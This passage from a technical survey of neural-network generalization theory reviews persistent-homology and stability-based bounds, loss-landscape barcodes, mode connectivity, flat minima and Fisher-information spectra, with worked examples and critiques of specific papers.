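In the second experiment, they trained the five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at different widths (numbers of channels per layer), with three seeds for each width. As such a network gets wider, its test accuracy can rise, fall and rise again, a pattern called double descent. But the generalization gap changed in only one direction over the range of widths where test accuracy dipped.

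The Euclidean dimension followed a double-descent pattern, so it tracked test accuracy rather than the gap. The loss-based dimension was unstable in the same range and tracked neither. Some of the narrower networks never reached 100% training accuracy, so Tan and colleagues stopped every run after 250,000 steps. The theory concerns trajectories near a minimum, so incomplete convergence may account for part of the result. Tan and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean dimension may be related to how training converges, which would explain why it changes with width but does not follow the gap.

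### Can the bounds still be correct?

These results do not disprove the theorems, because an upper bound does not have to rank networks correctly. For instance, two networks with bounds of 0.5 and 0.6 can have actual gaps of 0.3 and 0.1.

Tan and colleagues' two main conjectures are that real training may violate the theorems' technical assumptions, and that the mutual information between the data and the trajectory may be much larger than the dimension. If the mutual information were 1,000, raising the dimension from 2 to 3 would increase the square root in the bound by only 0.05%. Large mutual information could also explain the random-label experiment, since a starting point that already fits random labels on the training examples may carry a lot of information about them. But nobody has measured the mutual information in these experiments, so the second conjecture remains untested.

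### Bounds that use algorithmic stability

A training procedure is stable if replacing a few training examples barely changes the result. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from a single trained network to a trajectory, and so removes the mutual information term from the bound.

Their condition concerns two training sets that differ in J examples. For any rule that picks a network from the trajectory on the first set, the trajectory on the second must contain a network whose loss on any given example differs from the picked network's loss by at most βJ, averaged over the randomness of training. A smaller β means a more stable training procedure.

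The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the n training examples into blocks of J.
2. Replace one block with new examples and train again. Stability limits how much this can change the losses.
3. Treat the removed block as J new examples, because the second trajectory does not depend on it. A standard bound for networks chosen independently of the data now applies to that block.

For a trajectory of T steps and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest gap is at most

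2√(2 log T / J) + 2Jβ.

Small blocks make the first term large, and large blocks make the second term large. At the best J, the total is proportional to β^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. A similar argument brings in the weighted lifetime sum E_α, giving the bound

β^(1/3) · (2 + 2B + 2B · 𝔼√(2 log(1 + K·E_α))),

where 𝔼 is the average over training sets and training randomness, and K depends on n, α, B and the Lipschitz constant along the trajectory.

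The new bound has several drawbacks. It limits the average gap over many training sets, whereas the earlier bounds hold with high probability for a single one. It works for Euclidean distance but generally not for the loss-based distance, which gave better correlations in most of the earlier experiments. It also shrinks more slowly as the training set grows. If β is proportional to 1/n, the bound falls like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is about six times n^(−1/2).

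Proving that β is small is also difficult. Even for convex losses, which are much simpler than those of neural networks, the guarantee can be of order T²/n. With T = 5,000 steps and n = 50,000 examples, T²/n is 500, which is too large to be useful for a loss of at most 1. Tuci and colleagues therefore estimated β by replacing 50 training examples, retraining for 500 steps, and comparing losses on a sample of examples. They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, because the definition of β covers every possible example.

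For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the actual worst-case gaps were 6.4 to 12.8 percentage points, and the estimated bounds were 68% to 105%. For GraphSAGE on the graph version of MNIST, the gaps were 4.6 to 5.5 points and the bounds were 48% to 76%. Two of the eight bounds exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. The cause appears to be an algebra error in the paper's formula for the best J, which divides by the cube root of log T instead of multiplying by it. With the correct J, those two bounds would be about 68% and 72%.

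These calculations use the version with log T, so they contain no topological quantity. They show that stability can give a numerical bound, although the bound depends on an estimated β. They do not show whether using the shape of the trajectory improves the bound.

### Controls in later experiments

Tuci and colleagues also report that smaller values of β tend to go with smaller gaps. The learning rate could again explain this, because lowering it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced β and the gap for both architectures. At a fixed learning rate, changing the batch size moved them in the same direction in only two of four comparisons.

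Their topological experiments used four learning rates, four batch sizes and five training-set sizes. As the theory predicts, the slope relating the lifetime sum to the gap became steeper with more training data, although the correlations tended to weaken. They computed each correlation across networks with different learning rates and batch sizes, and reported no partial correlations or conditional-independence tests. Their paper cites the work of Tan and colleagues only as one of several empirical studies of the PH dimension. The survey by Leroux and colleagues does not cite that work.

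Andreeva and colleagues partly controlled for hyperparameters by reporting separate coefficients for learning rate and batch size, since a measure that only follows the learning rate should fail when the learning rate is fixed. *Approximating Metric Magnitude of Point Sets* (2024) uses the same kind of coefficients for magnitude. Lengthening the trajectory from 5,000 to 10,000 points raised the average granulated coefficient by 0.14 for ordinary magnitude and by 0.09 for positive magnitude, so longer trajectories may reduce noise in these measures. But batch size can still confound the results when the learning rate is fixed, so a full control requires several seeds at each setting.

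In more recent theory, the learning rate directly affects the dimension. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, start from the observation that the largest curvature of the loss often stays near 2/η during training. In the bowl model, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so a curvature above 2/η makes the network overshoot by more each time. At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20, and a curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1. In a real network, other parts of the loss landscape can stop this growth, and the parameters may then move chaotically within a bounded set instead of settling at a point.

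Their sharpness dimension describes that set by comparing how strongly a training step stretches some directions and shrinks others. For ordinary gradient descent, these rates come from the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. One would therefore expect the sharpness dimension to change with the learning rate. Testing whether it predicts anything that the learning rate and batch size do not would require comparing networks that share both settings but differ in random seed.

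## Connected regions and barriers in the loss landscape

A training run covers very little of parameter space, so researchers also study the loss landscape around the points where training ends, to find out whether good networks form one connected region or several separated by barriers. They have found low-loss paths between separately trained networks and have proved that such paths exist when the networks are wide enough. Topological summaries of the whole landscape are less reliable because they are based on samples that cover almost none of it.

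### Raising a loss threshold

The sublevel set at threshold c is the set of points in parameter space where the loss is at most c. As c rises, new connected pieces of the set appear at local minima, and separate pieces merge at saddle points. The H0 barcode of the loss has one bar for each piece. When two pieces merge, the bar of the piece with the higher minimum ends.

Suppose a network has one parameter, and its loss has minima of 0.1 and 0.3 separated by a barrier that peaks at a loss of 0.8. As c increases, the set of parameter values with loss at most c gains its first connected piece at c = 0.1 and its second at c = 0.3, and the two merge at c = 0.8. The barcode therefore has one bar that starts at 0.1 and never ends, and another from 0.3 to 0.8.

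The end of a bar can also be defined in terms of paths. For a minimum p that is not the lowest one, the bar ends at

min over paths γ of (max over t of L(γ(t))),

where γ ranges over all paths from p to any point with lower loss. The bar from 0.3 to 0.8 has length 0.5, so every route from the worse minimum to a better point must pass through a rise in loss of at least 0.5.

A merge tree represents the same process in a tree whose leaves are minima and whose branches join at saddles. The tree determines the barcode and also shows which basins merge with which. Suppose the example has a third minimum of 0.5 behind a barrier of 0.7. Its bar runs from 0.5 to 0.7 whether the new minimum lies next to the minimum of 0.1 or the minimum of 0.3, but the merge trees differ. *LossLens* (2024), a visualization tool for loss landscapes, displays both summaries for this reason.

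### Barcodes of small networks

In *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019) computed these bars for networks with one to three hidden layers of two or three neurons each. The networks had to fit a wavy curve at 101 points. The researchers sampled random points from a box in parameter space, connected each point to its nearest neighbors, and added the points from lowest loss to highest. A point with no neighbors among those already added starts a new piece, and a point that connects two pieces ends a bar.

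All the bars lay well below a loss of 1, although the loss typically reached 200 or more within the box. The bars were also lower for deeper networks. Their upper ends lay between 0.55 and 0.65 with one layer of two neurons, between 0.35 and 0.45 with two such layers, and between 0.1 and 0.3 with three. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum with high loss.

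The comparison with 200 depends partly on the size of the box, since a larger box would include higher losses without changing these minima. The deeper networks also had more parameters and could fit the curve better, which lowers the minima even if the barriers above them stay equally high. How hard it is to leave a minimum depends on the length of its bar, and a lower bar is not necessarily shorter.

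The method proposed in the 2019 paper for larger networks starts with a path from one minimum to a lower one and uses gradient descent to move the whole path toward lower loss. The highest loss on the resulting path is an upper bound on where the bar ends, because the search may have missed a path with a lower maximum.

In *Loss barcode*, Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) report experiments with fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks on image and text data. The bars again moved down as the networks got deeper and wider. They found a connection between the length of a minimum's bar and the minimum's generalization error only "in certain situations".

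### Landscape profiles

Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, examined a small slice of the loss landscape around a larger trained network. The slice followed the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. They evaluated the loss at 41 values per direction, which gives 68,921 grid points in three dimensions and about 2.8 million in four. They then drew the merge tree as a profile of basins, where the width of each basin shows how many grid points belong to it.

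One experiment used networks trained to solve the advection equation, which describes a quantity carried along at a constant speed. Training fails when the speed is high. At low speeds, the networks had small errors and their profiles looked like smooth funnels. At high speeds, the profiles were flatter, rougher bowls with more saddles. At each extreme, profiles from five random seeds looked alike, but they varied at the speeds where training began to fail.

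Geniesse and colleagues conclude that better-performing models have simpler landscapes. But the speed is part of the loss function, so changing it changes the landscape regardless of how well training goes. Comparing different seeds at a single speed would be fairer because they share a loss function.

The second experiment used networks that outline pets in photographs and took slices of the loss landscape along two directions. The basins became deep after about five epochs, then flattened as training continued. Learning rates that were too low or too high left deeper basins. Steep walls accompanied success on the equation but poor training on the photographs, so steepness alone does not show how well a network has trained.

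### Reducing a merge tree to one score

*Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) scores a landscape by its average persistence. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, propose a weighted version called the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD):

SMAD = (1/k) Σ (pᵢ/R) · (wᵢ/N).

Here k is the number of minima, pᵢ is the height from minimum i to the saddle where its branch ends, and wᵢ is the number of grid points on that branch. R is the range of loss values in the sample, and N is the total number of points. They interpret a low score as a sign of a smooth landscape.

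The formula does not fully support that interpretation, because a low score can mean that the basins are shallow or that there are many of them. If k basins share all the points equally and each has a relative depth pᵢ/R of 0.5, the score is 0.5/k, which is 0.25 for two basins and 0.005 for a hundred.

The experiments gave mixed results. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, lowered the average SMAD of an image classifier by a factor of about 40, but the score without them varied widely between seeds (0.0057 ± 0.0098). In one language model, SMAD fell by 40% between two checkpoints while total curvature rose tenfold, so the two quantities can move in opposite directions. In a comparison of two architectures on ten molecular properties, SMAD did not significantly correlate with the difference in performance, but total curvature did.

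The most ambitious claim concerns six models that predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. SMAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the models' error on a new kind of data, but the correlation for ordinary test error, calculated from the same published table, is 0.90. Chen and colleagues also report that adding SMAD to ordinary test error cuts leave-one-out prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020. About 93% of the squared error without SMAD comes from a single model, the one trained without data augmentation, so the result needs to be tested on more models before anyone can rely on it.

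Tamim (2025), in *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics*, claims that total persistence explains 82% of the variation in the generalization gap among 50 image classifiers. The paper's printed code samples random changes to the parameters and computes the loss at each one, but then computes persistence from the changes alone. The results would therefore have nearly the same distribution for every network of the same size. Unless the experiments used different code, the paper is best treated as a proposal without supporting evidence.

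### What a sample can miss

The loss landscapes of even very small networks are hard to sample. The largest calculations that Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues mention use 100 million points and 15 dimensions. A grid of that many points in 15 dimensions has fewer than four values per axis. For Gogulapati's clothing network, a grid with only two values per axis would need so many points that the number has about 452,000 digits.

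A barrier between two minima along one path, or along every path within a slice, does not imply a barrier along every path in the full landscape. For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. Along the line y = 0, it has two minima, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a barrier of height 1 between them. When both parameters can vary, the circle connects these minima with no rise in loss.

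A coarse grid causes the opposite error. If neighboring grid points land on the two minima of the one-parameter example, the grid misses the ridge between them and the second bar disappears.

Chen and colleagues saw basins that were separate in a three-dimensional slice join in a five-dimensional one, and they regard the original barriers as artifacts of the smaller slice. The extra directions may well have provided a path around those barriers. But Chen and colleagues also note that higher-dimensional grids must be sparser, so some barriers might have fallen between the grid points. Any barriers that remain in five dimensions could also disappear in six.

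Sampling also makes the result depend on coordinates. The complete barcode stays the same under any continuous, reversible change of coordinates, but a slice along Hessian eigenvectors may not, because rescaling a trained network's ReLU neurons can alter those eigenvectors while keeping the network's function the same.

### Paths between trained networks

Searching for a path avoids much of the sampling problem. If the loss stays below 0.2 along an entire path, its two ends belong to the same connected piece of the sublevel set at 0.2, however many dimensions the space has. Failing to find such a path doesn't prove that the two points lie in separate pieces, since another search might succeed.

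Garipov and colleagues (2018) found low-loss paths between separately trained networks, as Tan, Long and colleagues (2023) recount in *Geodesic Mode Connectivity*. The existence of such paths, called mode connectivity, challenged the view that trained networks sit in isolated minima. The paths may have to curve, because the straight line between two networks often crosses a region of high loss.

The order of the neurons explains some of these barriers. Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases must output 1 for the input 1 and −1 for the input −1. One solution gives the first neuron incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the second neuron incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the neurons gives another solution. Halfway along the straight line between the two solutions, every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero and its mean squared error is 1.

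Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) reordered the neurons of one trained network to bring it closer to another and found straight paths between the two with no increase in loss. Their method worked for wide networks but could leave a barrier between narrower ones.

Tan, Long and colleagues trained two 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and reordered one to match the other, but the loss still rose sharply along the straight line between them. To find a path across this barrier, they looked for a geodesic, a shortest path, under the Fisher metric, which measures a parameter change by how much it changes the network's predictions.

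They placed 25 networks along the straight line, kept the two ends fixed, and adjusted the others to minimize

Σ JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the i-th network's predicted class probabilities for the training images, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The resulting path was longer than the straight line in ordinary distance but shorter in terms of changed predictions. The loss was low at every network on the path, for both training and test images.

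The search used no labels, so it did not lower the loss directly. It probably worked because both networks already classify most training images correctly, so a path that changes their predictions as little as possible is unlikely to introduce many errors. The experiment covers only one pair of networks, so it supports the idea that geodesics can connect trained networks, but not the researchers' broader hypothesis that they always do. It also does not compare the geodesic with a path from Garipov and colleagues' method.

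### When width guarantees a path

In the two-neuron example, even the best path between the two perfect networks has a barrier of 0.5. The first neuron's incoming weight must change from 1 to −1, and when it passes zero, only the second neuron can respond, to at most one of the two inputs. A third neuron removes the barrier. Without changing the output, it can take over the first neuron's role, which frees the first neuron to take over the second's, and so on until the first two neurons have swapped roles.

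The same idea proves a general theorem. Take N training examples, a network with one hidden layer of at least 2N neurons, and a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, such as squared error. Any two settings of the parameters can then be connected as follows:

1. Each neuron has N activations, one per training example, so at most N neurons are enough to reproduce the network's outputs. In both networks, gradually shift the outgoing weights onto such a set of neurons, keeping the outputs constant.
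2. At least N neurons in the first network now have outgoing weights of zero. Give them the incoming weights of the second network's active neurons, which has no effect on the outputs.
3. Gradually replace the first network's outgoing weights with the second's. The outputs move in a straight line, so the convex loss never exceeds the larger of its two end values.
4. Use idle neurons to put the active ones in the right order, as in the three-neuron example.

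Every sublevel set is therefore connected, and the H0 barcode is a single infinite bar. But the theorem requires networks much wider than those ordinarily used. For the 54,000 images in Gogulapati's training set, the required width is 108,000 neurons, while his widest hidden layer has 1,024. The proof also fails if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, because shifting the weights can raise the penalty. The theorem therefore does not explain the low-loss paths that experiments have found between networks of ordinary width.

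Training also may not be able to move freely through a connected low-loss region. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the weights of a two-layer network on a surface determined by their starting values. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a, the quantity a² − |w|² stays constant. If a starts at 2 and |w| at 1, this quantity is 3, so a can never fall below √3 and therefore cannot become negative. Larger steps and weight decay do not preserve the quantity exactly, so ordinary training may be able to escape the restriction.

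## The Fisher metric, a distance based on changed predictions

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change distances in parameter space, neural persistence and the curvature of the loss, even though the network computes the same function. The Fisher matrix avoids much of this problem because it measures a parameter change by how much the network's predictions change. Lengths measured this way do not depend on how the weights are scaled, but the matrix's eigenvalues, which researchers report most often, do.

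### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

A long-standing hypothesis holds that networks generalize better at flat minima than at sharp ones. If the loss barely rises when the weights are slightly wrong, the weights can be stored at low precision, and a network with a short description should overfit less. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object that rescaling the weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

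A network with two weights, a and b, and no ReLU shows this. It outputs abx for an input x. Suppose the correct output is x and the mean square of the inputs is 1. Half the mean squared error is then ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. On that curve, the Hessian has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its largest eigenvalue is a² + b². The network outputs x at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1), but the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second.

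Dinh and colleagues show that three common definitions of flatness fail for ReLU networks:

- The volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays almost as low. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve ab = 1 that never ends, and its area is infinite. The same holds for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless one of its weight matrices is zero, so all minima come out equally flat.
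- The largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. Rescaling can raise either without limit, and in deeper networks it can raise many eigenvalues at once.
- The largest rise in loss within a small fixed distance. A step of length 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss by about 0.01 at most. From (0.1, 10), the same length is enough to set a to zero, which raises the loss by 0.5.

They could not construct a similar failure for a version of the third definition that searches only a random subspace.

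The objection does not imply that ordinary training produces such lopsided networks. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalized well in earlier experiments tended to be flatter. Networks trained with the same optimizer from the same kind of random weights may keep similar scales, so flatness could still correlate with generalization among them. But flatness alone could not explain generalization, because each network has a sharper copy that generalizes equally well.

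Later work also found that the link between flatness and generalization depends on the setting. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimize sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, but these algorithms still find ones that generalize well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly.

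### Deriving the Fisher matrix

To compare predictions, one treats the network as a probability model p_w(y | x), which gives the probability of each output y for an input x when the parameters are w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predictions move when the parameters change from w to w + δ:

KL = 𝔼[log p_w(y | x) − log p_{w+δ}(y | x)].

The average 𝔼 runs over the inputs and over outputs drawn from the model p_w itself, so the correct labels play no part. The Fisher matrix comes from expanding this expression for a small δ:

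1. To second order, log p_{w+δ} equals log p_w + gᵀδ + ½δᵀSδ, where g is the gradient of log p_w with respect to the parameters and S is its matrix of second derivatives.
2. The average of g is zero. Since g = ∇p/p, its average is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The first-order term therefore disappears.
3. The second derivatives are S = ∇²p/p − ggᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason, so the average of S is −𝔼[ggᵀ].

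What remains is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = 𝔼[ggᵀ].

F is the Fisher matrix, and √(δᵀFδ) is the Fisher length of the step δ.

In the two-weight network, let the model be y = abx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then g = (y − abx)·x·(b, a). The squared noise and the squared input both average 1, so F has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + b², in the direction (b, a), and 0, in the direction (a, −b). A small step along (a, −b) scales one weight up and the other down by the same proportion, so their product stays the same to first order.

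This matrix is also the Hessian found above. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) explain in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* that, for squared error, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix minus a term that multiplies the network's errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. When the errors are zero, the two matrices are equal.

The table compares the exact divergence with the Fisher approximation for four steps. Both starting points have slope ab = 1.

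| Start (a, b) | Step | New slope | Exact divergence | ½ δᵀFδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| (1, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 2.02 | 0.520 | 0.510 |
| (10, 0.1) | (1, 0.01) | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The step (0.1, 0.1) has a far larger effect at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), as the larger eigenvalue indicates. But rescaling the step in the same way as the weights gives (1, 0.01). Taken from (10, 0.1), this step leads to the same new function as the original step from (1, 1) and has the same Fisher length.

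Some single numbers computed from the Fisher metric also have this property. Karakida and colleagues discuss one of them, the Fisher–Rao norm wᵀFw, which Liang and colleagues proposed as a measure of a network's capacity. In the example it equals (2ab)², which is 4 at both points.

### New coordinates and new points

Dinh and colleagues also object that describing the same network with different, suitably chosen parameters can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. Weight normalization, for example, changes the parameters by replacing a weight vector with a length and a direction.

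Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that the inconsistency comes from transforming some quantities but not others. A metric is a matrix G that gives each step δ the squared length δᵀGδ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. In the new coordinates, δ becomes Jδ and G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so the factors of J cancel and lengths stay the same. The Hessian H at a minimum transforms as G does, becoming J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹.

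Suppose the new coordinate of a single weight is ten times the old one. A step of 0.1 becomes a step of 1, and the metric falls from 1 to 0.01, so the squared length is 0.01 in both coordinates. The Hessian also falls by a factor of 100, which by itself would make the minimum look flatter, but the ratio G⁻¹H does not change. In many dimensions, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are the same in every coordinate system. Researchers usually work with G equal to the identity matrix and leave it out of the formula, so they forget to transform it.

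Kristiadi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the Laplace log marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for comparing models. When they rewrote one trained network with weight normalization and naively recomputed the score, it fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the training loss was identical.

The reply works for any metric, including the Euclidean one, so invariance under new coordinates is no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. It also doesn't resolve the rescaling objection, because the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two different points in one coordinate system. With a properly transformed Euclidean metric, their sharpness is still 2 and 100.01, respectively. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave symmetries to future work.

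A metric that treats the two points alike has to depend on the function, as the Fisher matrix does. But F then has a zero eigenvalue, so it has no inverse and the ratio F⁻¹H does not exist. The ratio can be restricted to directions where F is not zero, but for squared error with zero training error, H equals F, so the ratio is 1 in every such direction for every network. This version of sharpness does not change under rescaling, but it cannot rank networks that fit their training data perfectly.

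Changing the coordinates can change the sizes of the Fisher matrix's nonzero eigenvalues, but not how many there are. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, call this number the local dimensionality because it counts the independent ways a small parameter change can alter the predictions.

A loss of dimension is easily mistaken for a poor choice of coordinates. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models*, Esser and Nielsen (2026) study a mixture of two bell curves whose means differ by a small amount ε. The smallest nonzero Fisher eigenvalue is proportional to ε². They state that replacing the second mean with the difference between the means keeps the curvature well behaved as ε shrinks. But this replacement uses the same matrix J for every ε, so by the paper's transformation rule it can raise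 the smallest nonzero eigenvalue by a factor of at most about 2.6. That eigenvalue must therefore still go to zero as ε does.

### A few large eigenvalues and very many near zero

The Fisher matrix of a neural network, in raw weight coordinates, typically has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Karakida and colleagues derived this pattern for fully connected networks with random weights, in the limit of large width. If the width of every hidden layer is proportional to M, the average eigenvalue is proportional to 1/M and the largest to M.

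The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold grows at most in proportion to M, while the number of parameters grows like M², so in a very wide network nearly every direction has little effect on the output. The large eigenvalue comes from correlations between inputs. Some parameter changes push the outputs for many inputs the same way, and these effects add up. In networks with no biases and an odd activation function such as tanh, these correlations vanish and the formula for the largest eigenvalue no longer applies.

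The theory assumes random inputs and treats the network's forward and backward signals as independent. Karakida and colleagues compared its predictions with simulated tanh, ReLU and linear networks, and they agreed very well at large widths. They also used the largest eigenvalue λ to predict when gradient descent diverges. Without momentum, the learning rate must stay below 2/λ, the same threshold that Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues use in their work on the edge of stability. The prediction roughly matched the learning rate at which training on MNIST broke down during the first epoch, although the networks' weights were no longer purely random.

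These results cover the average, spread and maximum of the eigenvalues. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) notes that no one has yet derived their full distribution, and that the many smaller eigenvalues dominate once normalization removes the large outliers.

Some eigenvalues are exactly zero, for two reasons. Sun and Nielsen point out that a Fisher matrix computed from N inputs to a network with m outputs has at most mN nonzero eigenvalues. Gogulapati's clothing network, with 54,000 training pictures and ten outputs, can have at most 540,000. At least 961,770 of its 1,501,770 eigenvalues are therefore zero, though more pictures could make some of them positive. Other zeros come from the architecture, and no amount of data removes them. Each of the network's 1,984 hidden ReLU neurons has a rescaling direction that never affects the predictions.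 If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights, raising the weight from one of them to a neuron in the next layer and lowering the other's weight to that same neuron by an equal amount also has no effect.

Researchers call a model sloppy if its Fisher eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude without a clear gap. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, recounts that Transtrum and colleagues found these eigenvalues spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. Data only weakly constrain directions with small eigenvalues. For example, if a single parameter has Fisher information 0.0001 per observation, the Cramér–Rao bound implies that an unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 10,000 from one observation and at least 100 from a hundred.

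A sloppy direction still affects the predictions slightly, and changing the parameters' units can make its eigenvalue large. If the eigenvalue is exactly zero, moving in that direction has no first-order effect on the predictions, whatever the units. Models with such directions are singular and need a separate theory of degeneracy.

### Training paths in prediction space

If most parameter directions hardly affect predictions, networks with very different weights may still make similar predictions as they learn. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* by comparing only the networks' outputs. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture (fully connected, convolutional, residual or transformer), optimizer, learning rate, batch size and starting weights. About 70 checkpoints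 per run gave 151,407 models.

Each model becomes a point in prediction space, whose coordinates are its class probabilities for all 50,000 training images. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 leave nine free numbers per image, so the space has 450,000 dimensions. The distance between models u and v is the average Bhattacharyya distance,

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(p_u(c | xₙ) · p_v(c | xₙ)),

where c runs over the classes and xₙ over the N images. If one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and another gives them (0.9, 0.1), the distance for that image is 0.11. For two nearby settings of one network, d is approximately ⅛δᵀFδ, so it is a long-range relative of the Fisher length. Mao and colleagues preferred it to some other distances because those reach their maximum quickly when there are many images, which hides the structure.

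They then looked for a few coordinates that reproduce the distances between all pairs of models. The method resembles principal component analysis, except that some coordinates reduce the squared distance between two points instead of increasing it. The table shows how well the coordinates worked, as a percentage that Mao and colleagues call explained stress:

| Predictions | First 3 coordinates | First 50 coordinates |
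|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The ImageNet row comes from a smaller experiment with 792 models and three architectures.

Explained stress gives more weight to large, long-range structure because it adds up squared eigenvalues of the distance matrix. If one eigenvalue were 10 and a thousand others were 0.1, the first coordinate would account for 9% of their sum but 70% of the stress. The models therefore lie near a low-dimensional surface, and many small differences between them remain.

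Some of the similarity also comes from shared endpoints. Nearly all runs start close to equal probabilities for every class, which Mao and colleagues call ignorance, and successful runs end close to the correct labels, which they call truth. The first coordinate mostly follows distance from the truth. But the endpoints do not explain all of the similarity, because the networks also do not follow the shortest path between them. Along that path, the probability of the correct class rises at the same rate for every image, whereas real networks seem to learn easy images first and confusing ones later.

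Mao and colleagues measured each checkpoint's progress by the position of the nearest point on the shortest path, then compared whole runs at equal progress. Architecture made the most difference, followed by the optimizer and batch size, while weight decay and data augmentation usually mattered little. A large residual network followed a similar path to a small one but moved further along it in the same number of steps.

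Some checkpoints moved away from the common surface. About 1,500 checkpoints from 370 runs still had 90% training error but no longer assigned equal probability to every class. More than half of these runs eventually reached zero training error. Late in training, most of the checkpoints far from the surface came from runs that used Adam.

Networks that follow the same path on the training images can perform differently on new ones. The median test error was 9.6% for the large residual network and 39.7% for the fully connected one, although both had a median training error of 1.5% or less. Mao and colleagues also fitted some networks to random labels first, and these quickly joined the common path once training on correct labels began. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues used the same kind of initial training to produce networks that generalize worse.

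Researchers disagree somewhat about where the low dimension comes from. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes it to the task and supports this with an analysis of linear models, whose training paths resemble those of deep networks. It argues that the cause is not a lack of flexibility in the networks, since the deep networks in these experiments can reach zero training error. Mao and colleagues add that their few coordinates also capture most of the shortest path, which ordinary gradient descent does not follow, so gradient descent is probably not the direct cause.

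### What the approximations discard

The full Fisher matrix of Gogulapati's network would have about 2.3 trillion entries and take up roughly 9 terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore approximate the matrix for networks of ordinary size, and each approximation loses different information.

The diagonal approximation keeps one number per parameter and sets all other entries to zero. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the true matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the diagonal one has eigenvalues 1 and 1. For the step (0.1, −0.1), the approximation gives a divergence of 0.01, but the actual divergence is 0.00005. The approximation loses the free direction because that direction depends on the interaction between the two weights, which the diagonal entries leave out.

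Ky (2026), in *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories*, shows why results from full and diagonal Fisher matrices need separate treatment. Fisher width measures how large a fixed set of directions becomes after the Fisher matrix stretches it. In a logistic regression with 30 parameters and the full matrix, models trained with Adam and with gradient descent differed in width by about 0.5% on average at equal loss. In a network with two hidden layers and a diagonal matrix, the widths differed substantially. The experiments used different models as well as different matrices, so the cause is unclear, and Ky warns against applying the diagonal result to the full matrix.

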